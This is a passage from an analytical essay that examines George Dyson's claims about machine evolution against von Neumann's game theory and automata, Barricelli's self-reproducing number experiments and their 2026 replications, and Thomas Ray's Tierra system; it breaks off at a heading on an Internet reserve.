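Dyson also draws on von Neumann's conjecture about description. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had shown that a network of idealised neurons can do anything that someone can describe exactly in a finite number of words. Von Neumann wondered how often anyone could give such a description.

Von Neumann suspected that a very complicated machine's wiring diagram is easier to draw than its behaviour is to describe, although the opposite is true of a simple machine. His example was recognising a triangle. The definition is three lines arranged in a certain way, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with only the corners marked, and triangles that are just a patch of shading. Each case makes the description longer, and triangles are a tiny fraction of the likenesses that people can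 see. He estimated that about a fifth of the brain, some 2 billion switching elements, does nothing but organise what the eyes take in. He was not sure that any account of visual likeness could be simpler than a description of that part of the brain.

Von Neumann cited a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel in support, and admitted that he was twisting it a little. Burks could not identify the theorem and thought that some of Gödel's results pointed the other way, so he wrote to Gödel. Gödel guessed that von Neumann meant the proof that nobody can define truth for a language within that language. This shows that describing what a mechanism does may require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism itself. But Gödel added that it implies nothing about length, and that the description of the mechanism might well be the longer one.

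Gödel then suggested a better argument, based on Alan Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine if given the right instructions. The machine has a finite description, but a complete account of its behaviour would be an endless list of cases, because Turing had proved that no general procedure can predict what such machines will do. Gödel thought this might be the extreme case of something that also holds for finite mechanisms, such as brains. He called this idea "von Neumann's conjecture", and it is still unproven.

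In his 1997 book, Dyson wrote that von Neumann "believed" this, and added that describing a complex network's behaviour in formal logic "might" be intractable. Both are fair summaries. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) listed the idea as the second of three laws of artificial intelligence and removed the doubt. He called it the defining characteristic of a complex system, although von Neumann had said in the same lectures that nobody yet knew what complication was. He also added that any attempt at a formal description makes matters more complicated.

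Von Neumann's suspicion was about complete descriptions, which cover everything a system would do in all conceivable conditions. Much shorter descriptions are often good enough. For example, an optician can predict which letters on a chart a patient will misread without a diagram of the patient's brain. If von Neumann's suspicion is correct, no set of predictions about a global network would be complete, but Dyson should still make some.

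### Three players and a prize

Von Neumann proved his first major theorem about games in 1928. It shows that in a wide class of two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that limits their expected loss however well the opponent plays. He later wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Much of that book is about games with three or more players, where some players can combine against the rest.

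The simplest example is the three-player majority game. Any two players can form a pair and take 1 unit from the third. If Ann and Ben pair up and share equally, the payoffs to Ann, Ben and Cal are (1/2, 1/2, −1). The other two pairs give (1/2, −1, 1/2) and (−1, 1/2, 1/2). If no pair forms, everyone gets 0.

The winning pair has to split its gains equally, because a partner who gets less than half can be lured away. Suppose Cal, who is losing a whole unit, offers Ben 0.6 to change sides and keeps 0.4, and Ben accepts. Ann, who is now losing a unit, can then offer Cal an equal split, which gives him more than 0.4. Cal accepts, and Ben ends up with −1.

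The argument works for every other division. The payoffs must add up to 0, and nobody has to accept less than −1, so two players can both have 1/2 or more only if they have exactly 1/2 each and the third has −1. In any other division, at least two players have less than 1/2, and they would both gain by forming an equal pair. But no pair would both gain by moving from one of the three equal splits to another. If Ann drops Ben for Cal on equal terms, Cal gains, but Ann still gets 1/2, so she has no reason to switch.

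Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore count all three divisions together as a solution. The solution specifies what each partner receives, but who the partners are depends on friendship, habit or luck, which the theory doesn't cover.

The haggling also depends on payoffs that players can divide and transfer, as they can with money. Forgó (2004) credits von Neumann with laying the foundations for cooperative games of this kind. Players must also be able to trust agreements, which Hobbes thought possible only if some power enforced them.

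### Life against nature

Dyson applies the idea of coalitions to much more than card games. He thinks von Neumann saw life and nature as opponents in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gains equal the other's losses. Physics supplies the rules, and economics is the study of how organisms and organisations improve their chances of reward, for which the key is to form coalitions. Dyson finds them among molecules, cells, groups of neurons, organisms, languages and ideas. He regards a species as an enduring coalition, and suggests that biology as a whole may even form coalitions with the air and the rocks, which would otherwise be on nature's side. He also describes the symbiogenesis of Merezhkovsky and Kozo-Polyansky as "a succession of coalitions between simpler organisms".

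The zero-sum game with nature comes from a mathematical device. Many real games are not zero-sum, since all the players can gain at once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to convert such a game by adding an imaginary player who loses whatever the others gain. If three traders make a joint profit of 10, the imaginary player loses 10, and the total is zero. Dyson notes that this player is "fictitious" and "impartial", and that people sometimes call it Nature. Because the device works for any game, calling life a zero-sum game against nature adds no information about life. The imaginary player exists only to make the total zero and makes no moves, so it can't oppose anyone or join a coalition.

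A similar problem affects Dyson's three-player game, in which he suspects that nature has sided with the machines against people. If this is a majority game, people are the third player, who loses. But game theory allows all three possible pairs equally, so Dyson's suspicion may be right, but it has to rest on evidence about nature and machines.

Coalitions also differ from symbiogenesis in that their members can leave, a difference Dyson doesn't discuss. Ann's share is safe only because she could leave Ben for Cal. Mitochondria can't leave the cell, so they are no longer players. Such a union might start as a coalition in von Neumann's sense, but the term describes the finished cell poorly. It describes the users of a network better, since they can still go elsewhere.

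### Intelligence from an economy

Dyson links self-copying machines and coalitions most boldly when he writes in his 1997 book that economic principles are "the only known way to evolve intelligent systems" from parts that are not intelligent. The idea goes back at least to a letter von Neumann wrote to Ulam in December 1939. Von Neumann thought the "Stock Exchange boys" were stupid, but he refused to accept their stupidity as an explanation of share prices. Dyson treats the question of what does explain prices as the start of *Theory of Games*, and credits that book with showing how to build a reliable economy out of unreliable parts.

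Von Neumann returned to unreliable parts in his work on automata. He assumed that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each firing about ten times a second for 60 years (2 × 10⁹ seconds), which makes about 2 × 10²⁰ firings in a lifetime. If a single failure could kill, neurons would have to fail less than once in 10²⁰ firings, and he doubted that they were nearly that reliable. He concluded that organisms must be able to keep working despite errors, and in 1952 he lectured on how to build reliable systems from unreliable components.

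Voting is a simple way to do this. Suppose three components each give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and the system adopts the answer that at least two give. If their errors are independent, the system is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028).

But making a system more reliable doesn't make it more intelligent. Three faulty adding machines that vote make a more reliable adding machine, but it can still only add. Dyson's remark replaces "unreliable" with "unintelligent", a change that von Neumann's results do not cover. Miller and Drexler expressed a similar hope in *Comparative Ecology*, where they looked to evolution and other kinds of order without design to learn how to build systems that become more effective, "even intelligent". The resemblance doesn't prove that Dyson borrowed the idea from them.

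Even the claim about reliability is weaker for markets than for circuits. Voting works when errors are independent, but traders copy one another. Dyson, writing during a financial crisis, conceded that the economy does not completely filter out irrational behaviour. The words "only known way" are also wrong now, because engineers have trained large networks of simple artificial neurons to do intelligent work without any market among the neurons. The remark could still be true if "economic principles" included every process that rewards some parts over others, but the term would then also cover natural selection.

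### Designed machines and reasoning players

Both theories start with a designer, which Dyson's thesis is supposed to do without. Von Neumann restricted himself to automata that "we know completely because we made them", and he chose every unit and every connection between them. Dyson draws much the same contrast in *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (2019), where he says that a very deliberate group of people set out to build the first digital machines, whereas today's large computing systems are growing with nobody organising them. The automaton is therefore evidence about what a machine can do once it exists, but it is not an example of one that arose without a designer.

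Coalition theory can't explain where reasoning came from, because it assumes from the start that players are intelligent enough to reason. Ann, Ben and Cal compare offers, predict each other's next moves and keep their bargains. *A Beautiful Math* (2006), a book on game theory, describes the highest possible payoff as every rational participant's presumed goal.

Dyson has a reasonable answer to this, because selection can take the place of calculation. Biologists have applied game theory to evolution by counting offspring instead of money and treating strategies as inherited rather than chosen. Cells that do well together leave more descendants without comparing offers. This supports the general idea that joining a coalition is beneficial, but not the equal split or the rest of von Neumann's solution, which rely on players who can threaten to leave.

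Dyson could also have made more use of the automaton as a clear example of a whole with an ability that none of its parts has. Von Neumann pointed out that neither A nor B can reproduce itself, and that C can only switch the others on, tie things together and cut them loose, yet the three together can reproduce. He explained exactly how this works, so there is no need to appeal to emergence.

In nature, A, B and C are no use for reproduction until they meet, so it is not obvious why selection would preserve them separately until then. Computers and programs avoid this difficulty because people keep making factories, programs for copying and control systems that are each useful to them, just as they kept making Butler's watches. The parts of a self-reproducing system could therefore accumulate and combine without anyone intending the whole, even though someone designed every part. This is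 the strongest support in von Neumann's work for undesigned machine evolution, and it depends on the people whom Dyson includes in his network.

But self-copying and coalitions are not yet evidence of intelligence. The automaton solves no problem other than copying itself, and a pair in the majority game ends up richer than the player it excludes but not more intelligent. Von Neumann also noticed a danger in systems whose parts act on their own. He said that when several organs can each take control in an emergency, they may stop cooperating and turn against each other.

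## Barricelli's number organisms, 1953 to 1963

Von Neumann designed every part of his automaton, which existed only on paper. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli instead ran experiments on the computer that von Neumann had built in Princeton. He wrote a few rules for how numbers copy themselves, scattered numbers at random through part of the memory, and watched what formed. Dyson values these experiments partly because Barricelli could watch numbers join within minutes, while the joining that formed the first complex cells happened long before there were biologists to see it.

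Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian born in Rome in 1912, settled in Norway in 1936 and taught at the University of Oslo. He never earned a doctorate. In *Creative Evolution*, the media theorist Alexander Galloway repeats a story that Barricelli's examiners told him to cut a 500-page dissertation to 50 pages, and that he gave up the degree instead. Simen Gaure, whom Dyson quotes, placed him on "a thin line between being truly original and being a crank".

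Barricelli published his first results in Italian in 1954, in a Milan journal that closed ten years later. Taylor and Bianchi (2026), in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, believe this was the first published account of experiments in computational evolution. They have little doubt that it would have shaped the study of artificial life if researchers had known of it when that field formed in the 1980s. He published a fuller account in English in 1962.

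### Why selection was not enough

Barricelli wanted to know whether symbiogenesis could start an evolutionary process like the one in biology. Bacteria and viruses evolve quickly enough for a laboratory test, but an experimenter can't easily rule out other causes for their changes. In a world of numbers, only what the rules allow can happen, so if numbers evolved there, copying, mutation and selection would have to be the explanation.

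Barricelli's 1962 paper, *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, begins with a world without symbiosis. Each number stays in place and produces a copy of itself some distance away, and when two numbers collide, a new number may appear. The numbers that survive best become more common, so selection takes place, but however many mutations occur, the result is still a plain number. He thought genes were similarly limited, because most of the smallest separable genes come in only two or three forms and selection can only pick the best.

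When genes associate, selection has many more variants to act on. If each gene comes in two forms, *n* genes joined together come in 2ⁿ forms, which is about a million for 20 genes and more than 10³⁰ for 100. The English version of the 1954 paper, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, cautiously concludes that evolution needs at least one principle besides Darwin's, and that the symbiosis of genes may be that principle.

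The argument is sound for his numbers because each memory location holds only one number. It is weaker for genes because a copying error can lengthen a strand of DNA, giving selection more material to act on without any union.

### The machine and the rules

The Princeton computer stored 40,960 bits, or about five kilobytes, in forty Williams tubes, cathode-ray tubes that held each bit as a spot of charge. Operating systems and programming languages did not exist yet, so Barricelli wrote his instructions in binary.

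Barricelli's universe, as he called it, was a ring of 512 cells. Each cell was either empty or held an eight-bit number, so one generation took up a tenth of the computer's memory. He chose the starting numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. In *Barricelli's Universe*, Dyson dates the first run to 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953.

Barricelli called the rules of this world norms. The copying norm works as follows, in the form that Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, used when they rebuilt the system:

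1. A number *n* at position *a* copies to position *a* + *n* in the next generation. Positive numbers therefore go to the right and negative numbers to the left. The original does not stay where it was.
2. If the cell at *a* + *n* held a different number *m* in the last generation, *n* also copies to *a* + *m*.
3. If that cell held a number too, say *k*, then *n* also copies to *a* + *k*, and so on. The chain stops when a copy lands in a cell that was empty, or when *n* would land in the same cell twice.

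A number alone on the ring moves but never multiplies. If the ring contains only a +1 at position 0, that +1 will be at position 1 in the next generation and position 2 in the one after. A second +1 next to it doesn't let either multiply, because only a different number allows an extra copy.

Now put +1 at position 0 and −1 at position 1. The +1 copies to position 1. That cell held −1, so the +1 also copies one place to the left of where it started, to position −1. In the same way the −1 copies to position 0, where there was a +1, and so also to position 2. Two numbers have become four. Applying the rule again gives six:

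| Generation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | +1 | −1 | | |
| First | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Second | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The four numbers of the first generation make eight copies, but two +1s land on position 0 and two −1s on position 1, and when identical numbers meet only one remains. Neither number could have multiplied without the other, but together they extend the pattern by one cell at each end in every later generation. At that rate it would fill the ring of 512 cells in 255 generations.

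Under this rule, a number can multiply only when other numbers are present, but those others do not necessarily multiply too. Suppose there is a 2 at position 0, a 5 at position 2 and a −4 at position 5. The 2 copies to position 2. Because the 5 is there, the 2 also copies to position 5, and because the −4 is there, it also copies to position −4, which is empty. The 5 and the −4 each land in an empty cell, so they only move. After one generation there are three 2s but still only one 5 and one −4.

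A second set of norms covers collisions between different numbers. The simplest leaves the cell empty, so no new number ever appears. The others allow mutation. For example, a 3 at position 0 and a −4 at position 7 might both copy to position 3. Under Barricelli's norm A, if that cell was empty in the last generation, it receives a number equal to the distance between the nearest numbers on either side of it, which here is 7. The new number is positive if those neighbours have the same sign and negative otherwise, so the result is −7. If the cell was occupied, it becomes empty. Norm B subtracts one from the distance, and norm C uses the difference between the two neighbours instead. Barricelli also tried mutations based on random numbers and got comparable results, so the main findings do not depend on one particular formula.

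### What formed

Barricelli found that the numbers soon settled into repeating patterns. In one small trial with only the numbers 5, 1 and −3 and no mutation, the sequence 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty formed within a few generations and then spread everywhere. He called such a pattern a symbioorganism, a self-reproducing structure formed by the symbiotic association of several self-reproducing parts.

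In another trial, Barricelli set each of 80 cells in a row by tossing two coins. Two heads gave 1, two tails gave −1, and one of each left the cell empty. Within 100 generations several different organisms had formed, including the pair 1, −1 from the example above. Another organism, when alone, lost its numbers one after another until none remained. When Barricelli placed it beside the pair 1, −1, it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed the pair. He called this organism, which nobody had planned but the copying norm allowed, a parasite.

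The organisms could also cross. Barricelli placed (9, −11, 1, −7) to the left of (5, −11, 1, −3), and where they met, (5, −11, 1, −7) formed, with its first number from one parent and its last from the other. When he swapped the parents' positions, he got the complementary mixture, (9, −11, 1, −3). Crossing the two mixtures gave the original parents back. Not all organisms crossed so neatly, and often one or both of the mixtures could not survive beside the parents. Crossing follows from the norm for copying, without a rule of its own, since a number that lands among a neighbouring organism's numbers may fit into the pattern there.

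Self-repair has a similar explanation. Barricelli deleted a large share of the numbers at random from a row of about five copies of one organism, and the copies restored the original pattern in a few generations. None could have done so alone, but each had lost different numbers, so together they still had most of the pattern. He observed that repair was more likely to succeed when more organisms took part. He compared this to radiation-damaged viruses, which can recover when several infect the same bacterium. Repair was often incomplete, and an organism that survived with a number missing became a mutant.

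### Five thousand generations

Barricelli ran the larger experiments in Princeton in 1953, 1954 and 1956. Parasites were a problem from the start, especially single numbers that multiplied as the 2 does in the example above. They made several copies per generation, overwhelmed the more complex organisms and brought evolution to a halt. He changed the copying norm so that such a number could reproduce only once per generation. Under this rule, the 2 would have made two copies instead of three. He reported that without the advantage of speed, a dangerous parasite might turn into a harmless or even useful gene.

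The next obstacle was that a single primitive organism would take over the whole ring within a few hundred generations. Its numbers then no longer collided with any others, so no mutations appeared, and the same organism filled the ring for as long as Barricelli let the experiment run. He called this "organized homogeneity". For example, once the pair +1, −1 has filled the ring, the two numbers change places in every generation.

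Barricelli tried other mutation norms, but they usually just produced a different winner. Worse, under some norms a parasite destroyed its hosts and then starved, leaving the whole ring in disorder. New organisms occasionally arose in the disorder but never lasted. He admitted he did not fully understand why.

Barricelli eventually kept evolution going by varying the conditions. He applied different mutation norms in different parts of a ring, ran several rings side by side with slightly different copying norms, and every 200 or 500 generations exchanged stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between two of them. If one ring became uniform, an exchange brought in different numbers for its own to collide with. He kept some experiments going this way for more than 5,000 generations.

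One ring from 1956 shows what he gained by this. By generation 600, a few varieties of a single species occupied it, and all their numbers were multiples of 3. At generation 1,100 the ring was almost entirely disordered, but the species either survived in one area or came back through an exchange. Its pattern then grew more complex as new mutations replaced every original number several times over. By generation 1,600 all its numbers were multiples of 6. The pattern repeated every 72 places from about generation 1,800 until Barricelli stopped the run at generation 5,000, and evolution was slower throughout that period.

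Evolution had not stopped, however. Barricelli put the organism from generation 5,000 in one part of a ring and its ancestor from generation 1,800 in the rest, under the norms in which both had evolved. The descendant took over the whole ring within 27 generations. In a similar contest between two members of another species, the one from generation 4,000 replaced the one from generation 2,500 within 35 generations. This is good evidence of adaptation, because he compared the organisms directly and only the norms determined the winner. But it is evidence only that the organisms had become better at surviving in that ring, where the only thing to be good at was taking space from each other.

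The losing species in that run had arisen when an organism of the main species joined with one from a separate species, so that their numbers alternated along the row. This is much closer to symbiogenesis in the biological sense than the joining of single numbers, because Barricelli's single numbers could never reproduce alone, whereas the partners in the first complex cells could. The combined organism survived for a long time, but after generation 4,000 the main species wiped it out in every ring. One defeat does not prove much, and in Barricelli's direct test the winner had evolved for 1,000 generations longer. Still, Dyson's thesis suggests that the combined organism should have done better than its uncombined relatives, and it did worse.

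Barricelli's finding about crossing is more favourable. Mutations were much more frequent than changes by crossing, but most were harmful, and most of the new varieties that spread had come from crossing. He explained that many organisms reached a state in which changing any one number made them weaker, so only a change in two or more at once could improve them. If each of two necessary mutations occurs once in 10,000 copies, both occur together only once in 100 million. Crossing can bring in both at once from an organism that already has them, and the pieces it brings have already survived somewhere. Dyson illustrates the same saving with letters and words.

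Barricelli also argued that the common ancestry of life on Earth does not prove that life began here only once. Many unrelated organisms had formed early in the ring, but the successful ones eliminated the rest and prevented any new start. At generation 5,000 every surviving organism belonged to one family, so anyone who looked only then might conclude that life in the ring had begun once, by a lucky accident.

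Barricelli's own experience suggests that others would have had difficulty getting these results. When he applied the same method later, it was more likely to fail than succeed unless he went back to the same combination of norms, and he did not know why that combination worked.

### Learning to play Tac-Tix

The Princeton organisms had no task except to persist. Barricelli next asked whether he could select organisms for a skill that people would recognise. He chose Tac-Tix, a game by the Danish inventor Piet Hein in which players take turns removing adjacent counters from a row or column. He used a six-by-six board and ran the experiment on an IBM 704 computer at New York University in 1959 and at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1960.

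Barricelli wrote a program that interpreted an organism's numbers as instructions for choosing moves in a game. According to Ashford and colleagues, when two organisms competed for the same place in memory, they played the game and the winner reproduced. Better players would therefore leave more copies. Ashford and colleagues think this was probably the first experiment in what computer scientists now call evolutionary computation, the use of selection to find programs that perform a task.

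Barricelli scored the quality of play on a scale where 1 was the level he expected from a person playing the game for the first few times. Over 2,300 generations he measured a small but significant improvement. He estimated that an average above 1 might take 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours on the IBM 704. In 1963 he used the much larger Atlas computer at Manchester University, where the organisms briefly reached that level but improved no further. He attributed this to tight limits on the number of instructions and the amount of machine time each organism could use.

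Parasites also appeared here, where selection favored organisms that won games. One infected other organisms and relied on them to win its games, and it never developed a competent strategy of its own. It weakened its hosts but, unlike the parasites in Princeton, did not destroy them.

The game gave the organisms something like a body, a structure that acts on the world outside the genes. Dyson considers this a major step and compares it to the way living cells translate DNA into proteins. Because the interpreting program turned the numbers into valid instructions, a mutation was likely to produce another set of moves rather than nonsense. But Barricelli wrote the interpreter, picked the game and decided that winners should reproduce, which makes the experiment closer to selective breeding than to the undesigned evolution Dyson has in mind. Even with this help, the organisms never played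 better than human beginners.

### A species as a collective intelligence

In a later review of his experiments, which Dyson quotes, Barricelli argued that hereditary rules organise the genes of all the members of a species into "a collective intelligence mechanism" for solving new problems quickly. Although evolution depends on random mutation, crossing and selection, he did not consider it "a blind trial-and-error process". He reasoned that intelligence tests measure the ability to solve problems, and that species have solved a great many.

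His account of crossing explains how this might work. Without crossing, useful mutations in two different individuals compete, and one must usually disappear before its line can acquire the other. With crossing, mutations in hundreds of genes can spread simultaneously and later combine in the same descendants. Barricelli cited the statistician Ronald Fisher's estimate that crossing speeds up adaptation by a factor of several thousand. The search goes on across the whole population rather than in any one individual, so it does count as collective intelligence.

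This is a limited kind of intelligence, though. A species can test an answer only by having some of its members live or die with it, and it can't anticipate a problem. Barricelli also claimed that the mechanism exists to ensure maximum speed and efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with his own rings, some of which never changed again after the first primitive organism filled them. His claim rests much more on what evolution has achieved in living things than on the results of his number experiments.

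He was more careful about whether the numbers were alive. He opened the 1962 paper by stating that they were not living in the usual sense, and asked readers not to credit them with "a little too many of the properties of living beings". He had borrowed words such as "gene", "parasite" and "crossing" because they were easy to remember, but he used them as names for mathematical concepts. He also refused responsibility for any interpretation that did not follow rigorously from the facts he presented.

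Galloway writes that Barricelli nevertheless thought of his number organisms as true organisms, not simply models. The 1962 paper gives some support to both views. Barricelli denied that his organisms were models "any more than living organisms are models", and said that asking whether they are alive makes no sense until someone defines life clearly. He preferred to ask whether living things are symbioorganisms. If they are, then living things and his numbers belong to the same class, and neither imitates the other.

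Barricelli was less cautious elsewhere in the same paper, where he wrote that symbiogenesis has probably occurred on every planet or moon with enough interconnected chemical reactions of the right kind. He saw no reason in principle why other kinds of symbioorganism could not become as complex as life on Earth, unless their conditions severely limited them. His own experiment may well have had such a limit, since growth in his best run stopped at 72 numbers.

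### The 2026 replication

For decades few people could check any of this, because copies of the early papers were hard to find and the Princeton machine was long gone. Rhizome reported that Galloway re-created the 512-number experiment in colour for his essay so that viewers could see where one organism gave way to another. Taylor (2026), in *Barricelli translation and commentary submitted*, describes rewriting the 1954 simulation in a modern programming language to regenerate the original paper's figures.

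Ashford and colleagues presented a reconstruction of the system from Barricelli's 1957 paper at a workshop in Copenhagen in 2026, and published their code. In one set of runs, they placed ten random numbers in the middle of a ring of 256 cells and ran the system for 512 generations, using the norm that leaves a cell empty after a collision. They counted the occupied cells and copying attempts in each generation and tracked which numbers became common. The population grew gradually when the ring started nearly empty. When it started crowded, collisions destroyed most of the numbers at once, and the survivors then filled the space again. They also measured how disordered each generation was and how much information any two generations shared.

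These results confirm that order spreads from a random start. They do not test evolution, because the norm in those runs never creates a new number. The group also did not track stable sequences, so they counted numbers rather than organisms. They thought Barricelli had lacked the resources to establish properties such as self-repair rigorously, and they proposed aiming a single extra number at an organism from various distances and recording how often the organism survives. They left this test and any return to Tac-Tix for later.

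They tried two things that Barricelli had only suggested. In a two-dimensional version, where pairs of numbers gave a direction and a distance, repeating patterns formed and spread in waves. They judged these runs only by eye.

The other experiment replaced the numbers with the four letters of DNA. In one version, strands could only grow longer, one letter at a time. In the other, strands could also pair with matching letters and then split, so that each half served as a pattern for a new partner. Ashford and colleagues ran each version 50 times for 400 cycles and looked for short sequences that occurred more than once. Sequences of two to four letters soon repeated in both versions, as expected by chance. Among sequences of six to eight letters, repeats made up at least a tenth of the total in many runs with pairing and splitting, but rarely in runs without them. This difference is not very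 surprising, since only the version with pairing and splitting can copy a strand.

Barricelli's most important results still rest mainly on his own reports. Ashford and colleagues describe his claim that uneven norms and exchanges between rings overcame uniformity, but do not report a test of it. Thousands of such rings with varied norms could be run on a modern laptop to measure how often evolution continues and how long the organisms get when it does.

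### Dyson's use of the experiments

Dyson calls the number organisms coalitions, which connects them with von Neumann's game theory. The word suits them better than it suits mitochondria, because a number can leave one organism and join another. But numbers can't bargain, so von Neumann's results about dividing gains don't apply.

In one place Dyson makes the organisms sound more Darwinian than Barricelli did. After reporting that they evolved from the shuffled cards, he quotes Barricelli as describing a class of numbers that can reproduce and change, in which the conditions for Darwinian evolution "would appear to be present". In the 1962 paper, that passage describes the earlier world without symbiosis, and Barricelli then explains why such numbers will never evolve into anything complex. The slip doesn't help Dyson, whose thesis requires Barricelli's actual point that selection can't build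 anything complex until the numbers join together.

The experiments support that point only with a large qualification. Barricelli wrote the copying norm to make cooperation, in his own words, "necessary for reproduction". Numbers that can't multiply without each other can become numerous only together, so their association alone shows little. But he did not write the form of that association into the norms. According to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life*, his laws determined which patterns lived and which died without his knowing the outcome in advance. Crossing, self-repair and parasites all appeared without a rule that called for them. Cooperation therefore took forms he had not designed, but under rules he had designed to require it, and he had to revise those rules repeatedly when parasites or uniformity brought everything to a stop.

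Barricelli's experiments still support part of Dyson's argument, because they show that code can copy, combine and undergo selection with no programmer planning the outcome. Dyson later describes commercial software as the descendant of Barricelli's numbers. The experiments offer much less support for his final claim, that joined parts can give rise to a higher intelligence. The Princeton organisms got better only at displacing each other, and those in the Tac-Tix experiments briefly played as well as a human beginner.

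Dyson compares the organisms to tropical fish in an aquarium and acknowledges that they were far simpler than any virus. He attributes their simplicity mainly to the machine, as Barricelli had in 1957 when he wrote that a few thousand genes could never produce more than extremely primitive organisms. Dyson answers that computer memory has since expanded explosively. But the organism of 1956 kept the same length for 3,200 generations in a ring that could have held a pattern seven times as long. Lack of space can't be the whole reason it stopped growing, and a larger memory might only have given it more room to fill with copies of itself.

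## Later experiments with programs that evolve on their own

Barricelli blamed the size of his computer for the simplicity of his number organisms. Later researchers had far more memory and time, so their experiments are a fairer test of whether programs that copy themselves with variation keep gaining abilities when nobody sets them a goal. Barricelli called this unlimited evolution, but it is now usually called open-ended evolution, according to Taylor and colleagues. At their seventh conference, artificial life researchers settled on 14 open problems for the field, about six of which directly or indirectly concerned open-ended evolution, according to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*. Most people equate it with growing complexity, although a system could in principle keep producing new forms no more complex than the old ones. Taylor and colleagues add that nobody has yet found satisfactory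 criteria for judging whether a system has achieved it.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Thomas Ray, a biologist who specialised in rain forests, skipped the origin of life and started with a program that could already copy itself. He hoped it would lead to something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared quite suddenly.

Ray's programs run on a simulated computer called Tierra, Spanish for "Earth". He simulated the machine partly for safety, since programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to remove. He also thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve, because almost any random change stops a program from working. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions. Instead of a numbered address, each jump carries a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the machine searches nearby memory for the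 complementary pattern. After a jump with the pattern 0001, for example, the program continues from the nearest 1110. Ray took this idea from molecules, which bind when their shapes fit together.

The program that starts each run, the ancestor, is 80 instructions long. It copies itself as follows:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
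2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies the 80 instructions into the new block one at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the copy a processor of its own.
5. It requests another block and makes the next copy.

Ray wrote the ancestor to help him debug the simulator, and gave it no ability beyond copying itself. He describes the rest of the system in a fuller paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. The memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and the programs take turns to run. Once the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue, which new programs join at the bottom. A program generally moves up a place when it makes an error, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to be deleted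 early, while sound ones last longer but become more likely to be deleted as they age.

The system mutates programs by flipping about one bit anywhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions it executes, and about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. It also occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrong, for instance by adding two instead of one.

### Parasites and resistant hosts

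A Tierran program could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run the code of any other program. This allowed parasites to evolve, usually within the first few million instructions of a run.

A single changed bit can produce a parasite. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If a mutation turns the 1100 into 1110, the program identifies the start of its copying routine as its own end and calculates its length as 45 instructions. It then copies only those 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine and can't reproduce on its own. But if there is an ancestor within a few hundred instructions, the offspring can find and run that neighbour's copying routine. This doesn't harm the neighbour directly, but the neighbour now has to compete for memory with a program little more than half its length.

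Some programs of length 79 were resistant to parasites. When Ray put one parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas parasites and ancestors could coexist indefinitely. Programs of length 79 dominated some runs for long periods, until a parasite of length 51 overcame their resistance. This parasite was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin.

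Other hosts exploited their parasites. One was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 places. When a parasite ran this host's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the host's location and length into the parasite's processor, which then made copies of the host. Such hosts drove the parasites to extinction and left a very uniform population. In that population, programs 61 instructions long could spread even though each could reproduce only beside another like itself. Programs 27 instructions long later invaded by occupying the space between two of these and intercepting control as it passed from one to the other.

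Ray planned none of these relationships, although he made them possible by letting programs run each other's code. They are good evidence that copying and mutation can produce an elaborate community without a designer, but weaker evidence for Dyson's idea of growth by joining. Although the 61-instruction programs depend on each other, they are all of one kind. Ashford and colleagues observe that Tierra and similar systems generally lack the lasting partnerships from which a new kind of organism could arise.

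### Longer programs without more complexity

Evolution in Tierra mostly made programs better at copying. Their efficiency could improve by a factor of 5.75 in a few hours. At the end of one run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that used a technique human programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to copy the next. The evolved program copied three instructions before jumping back, so it spent less time on checks and jumps. In an example in *Tierra Tutorial* (Ray and Hart 1999), the ancestor executes ten instructions for each one it copies, and a 72-instruction descendant executes six.

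Ray could allocate processor time to favour short programs, long programs or neither. When he favoured neither, populations stayed near the ancestor's length for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped within one or two million to lengths of roughly 400 to 800. They had not grown much beyond that range when he wrote. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* describes a run of this type in which the organisms grew in size but showed no increase in complexity. Ray later concluded in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of rich adaptation Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis".

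He had a plausible explanation for this. On a single machine, a program only has to copy itself quickly, and 20 to 60 bytes are enough for that. A more complex program takes longer to copy, so it loses the competition whatever else it can do.

### A reserve on the Internet

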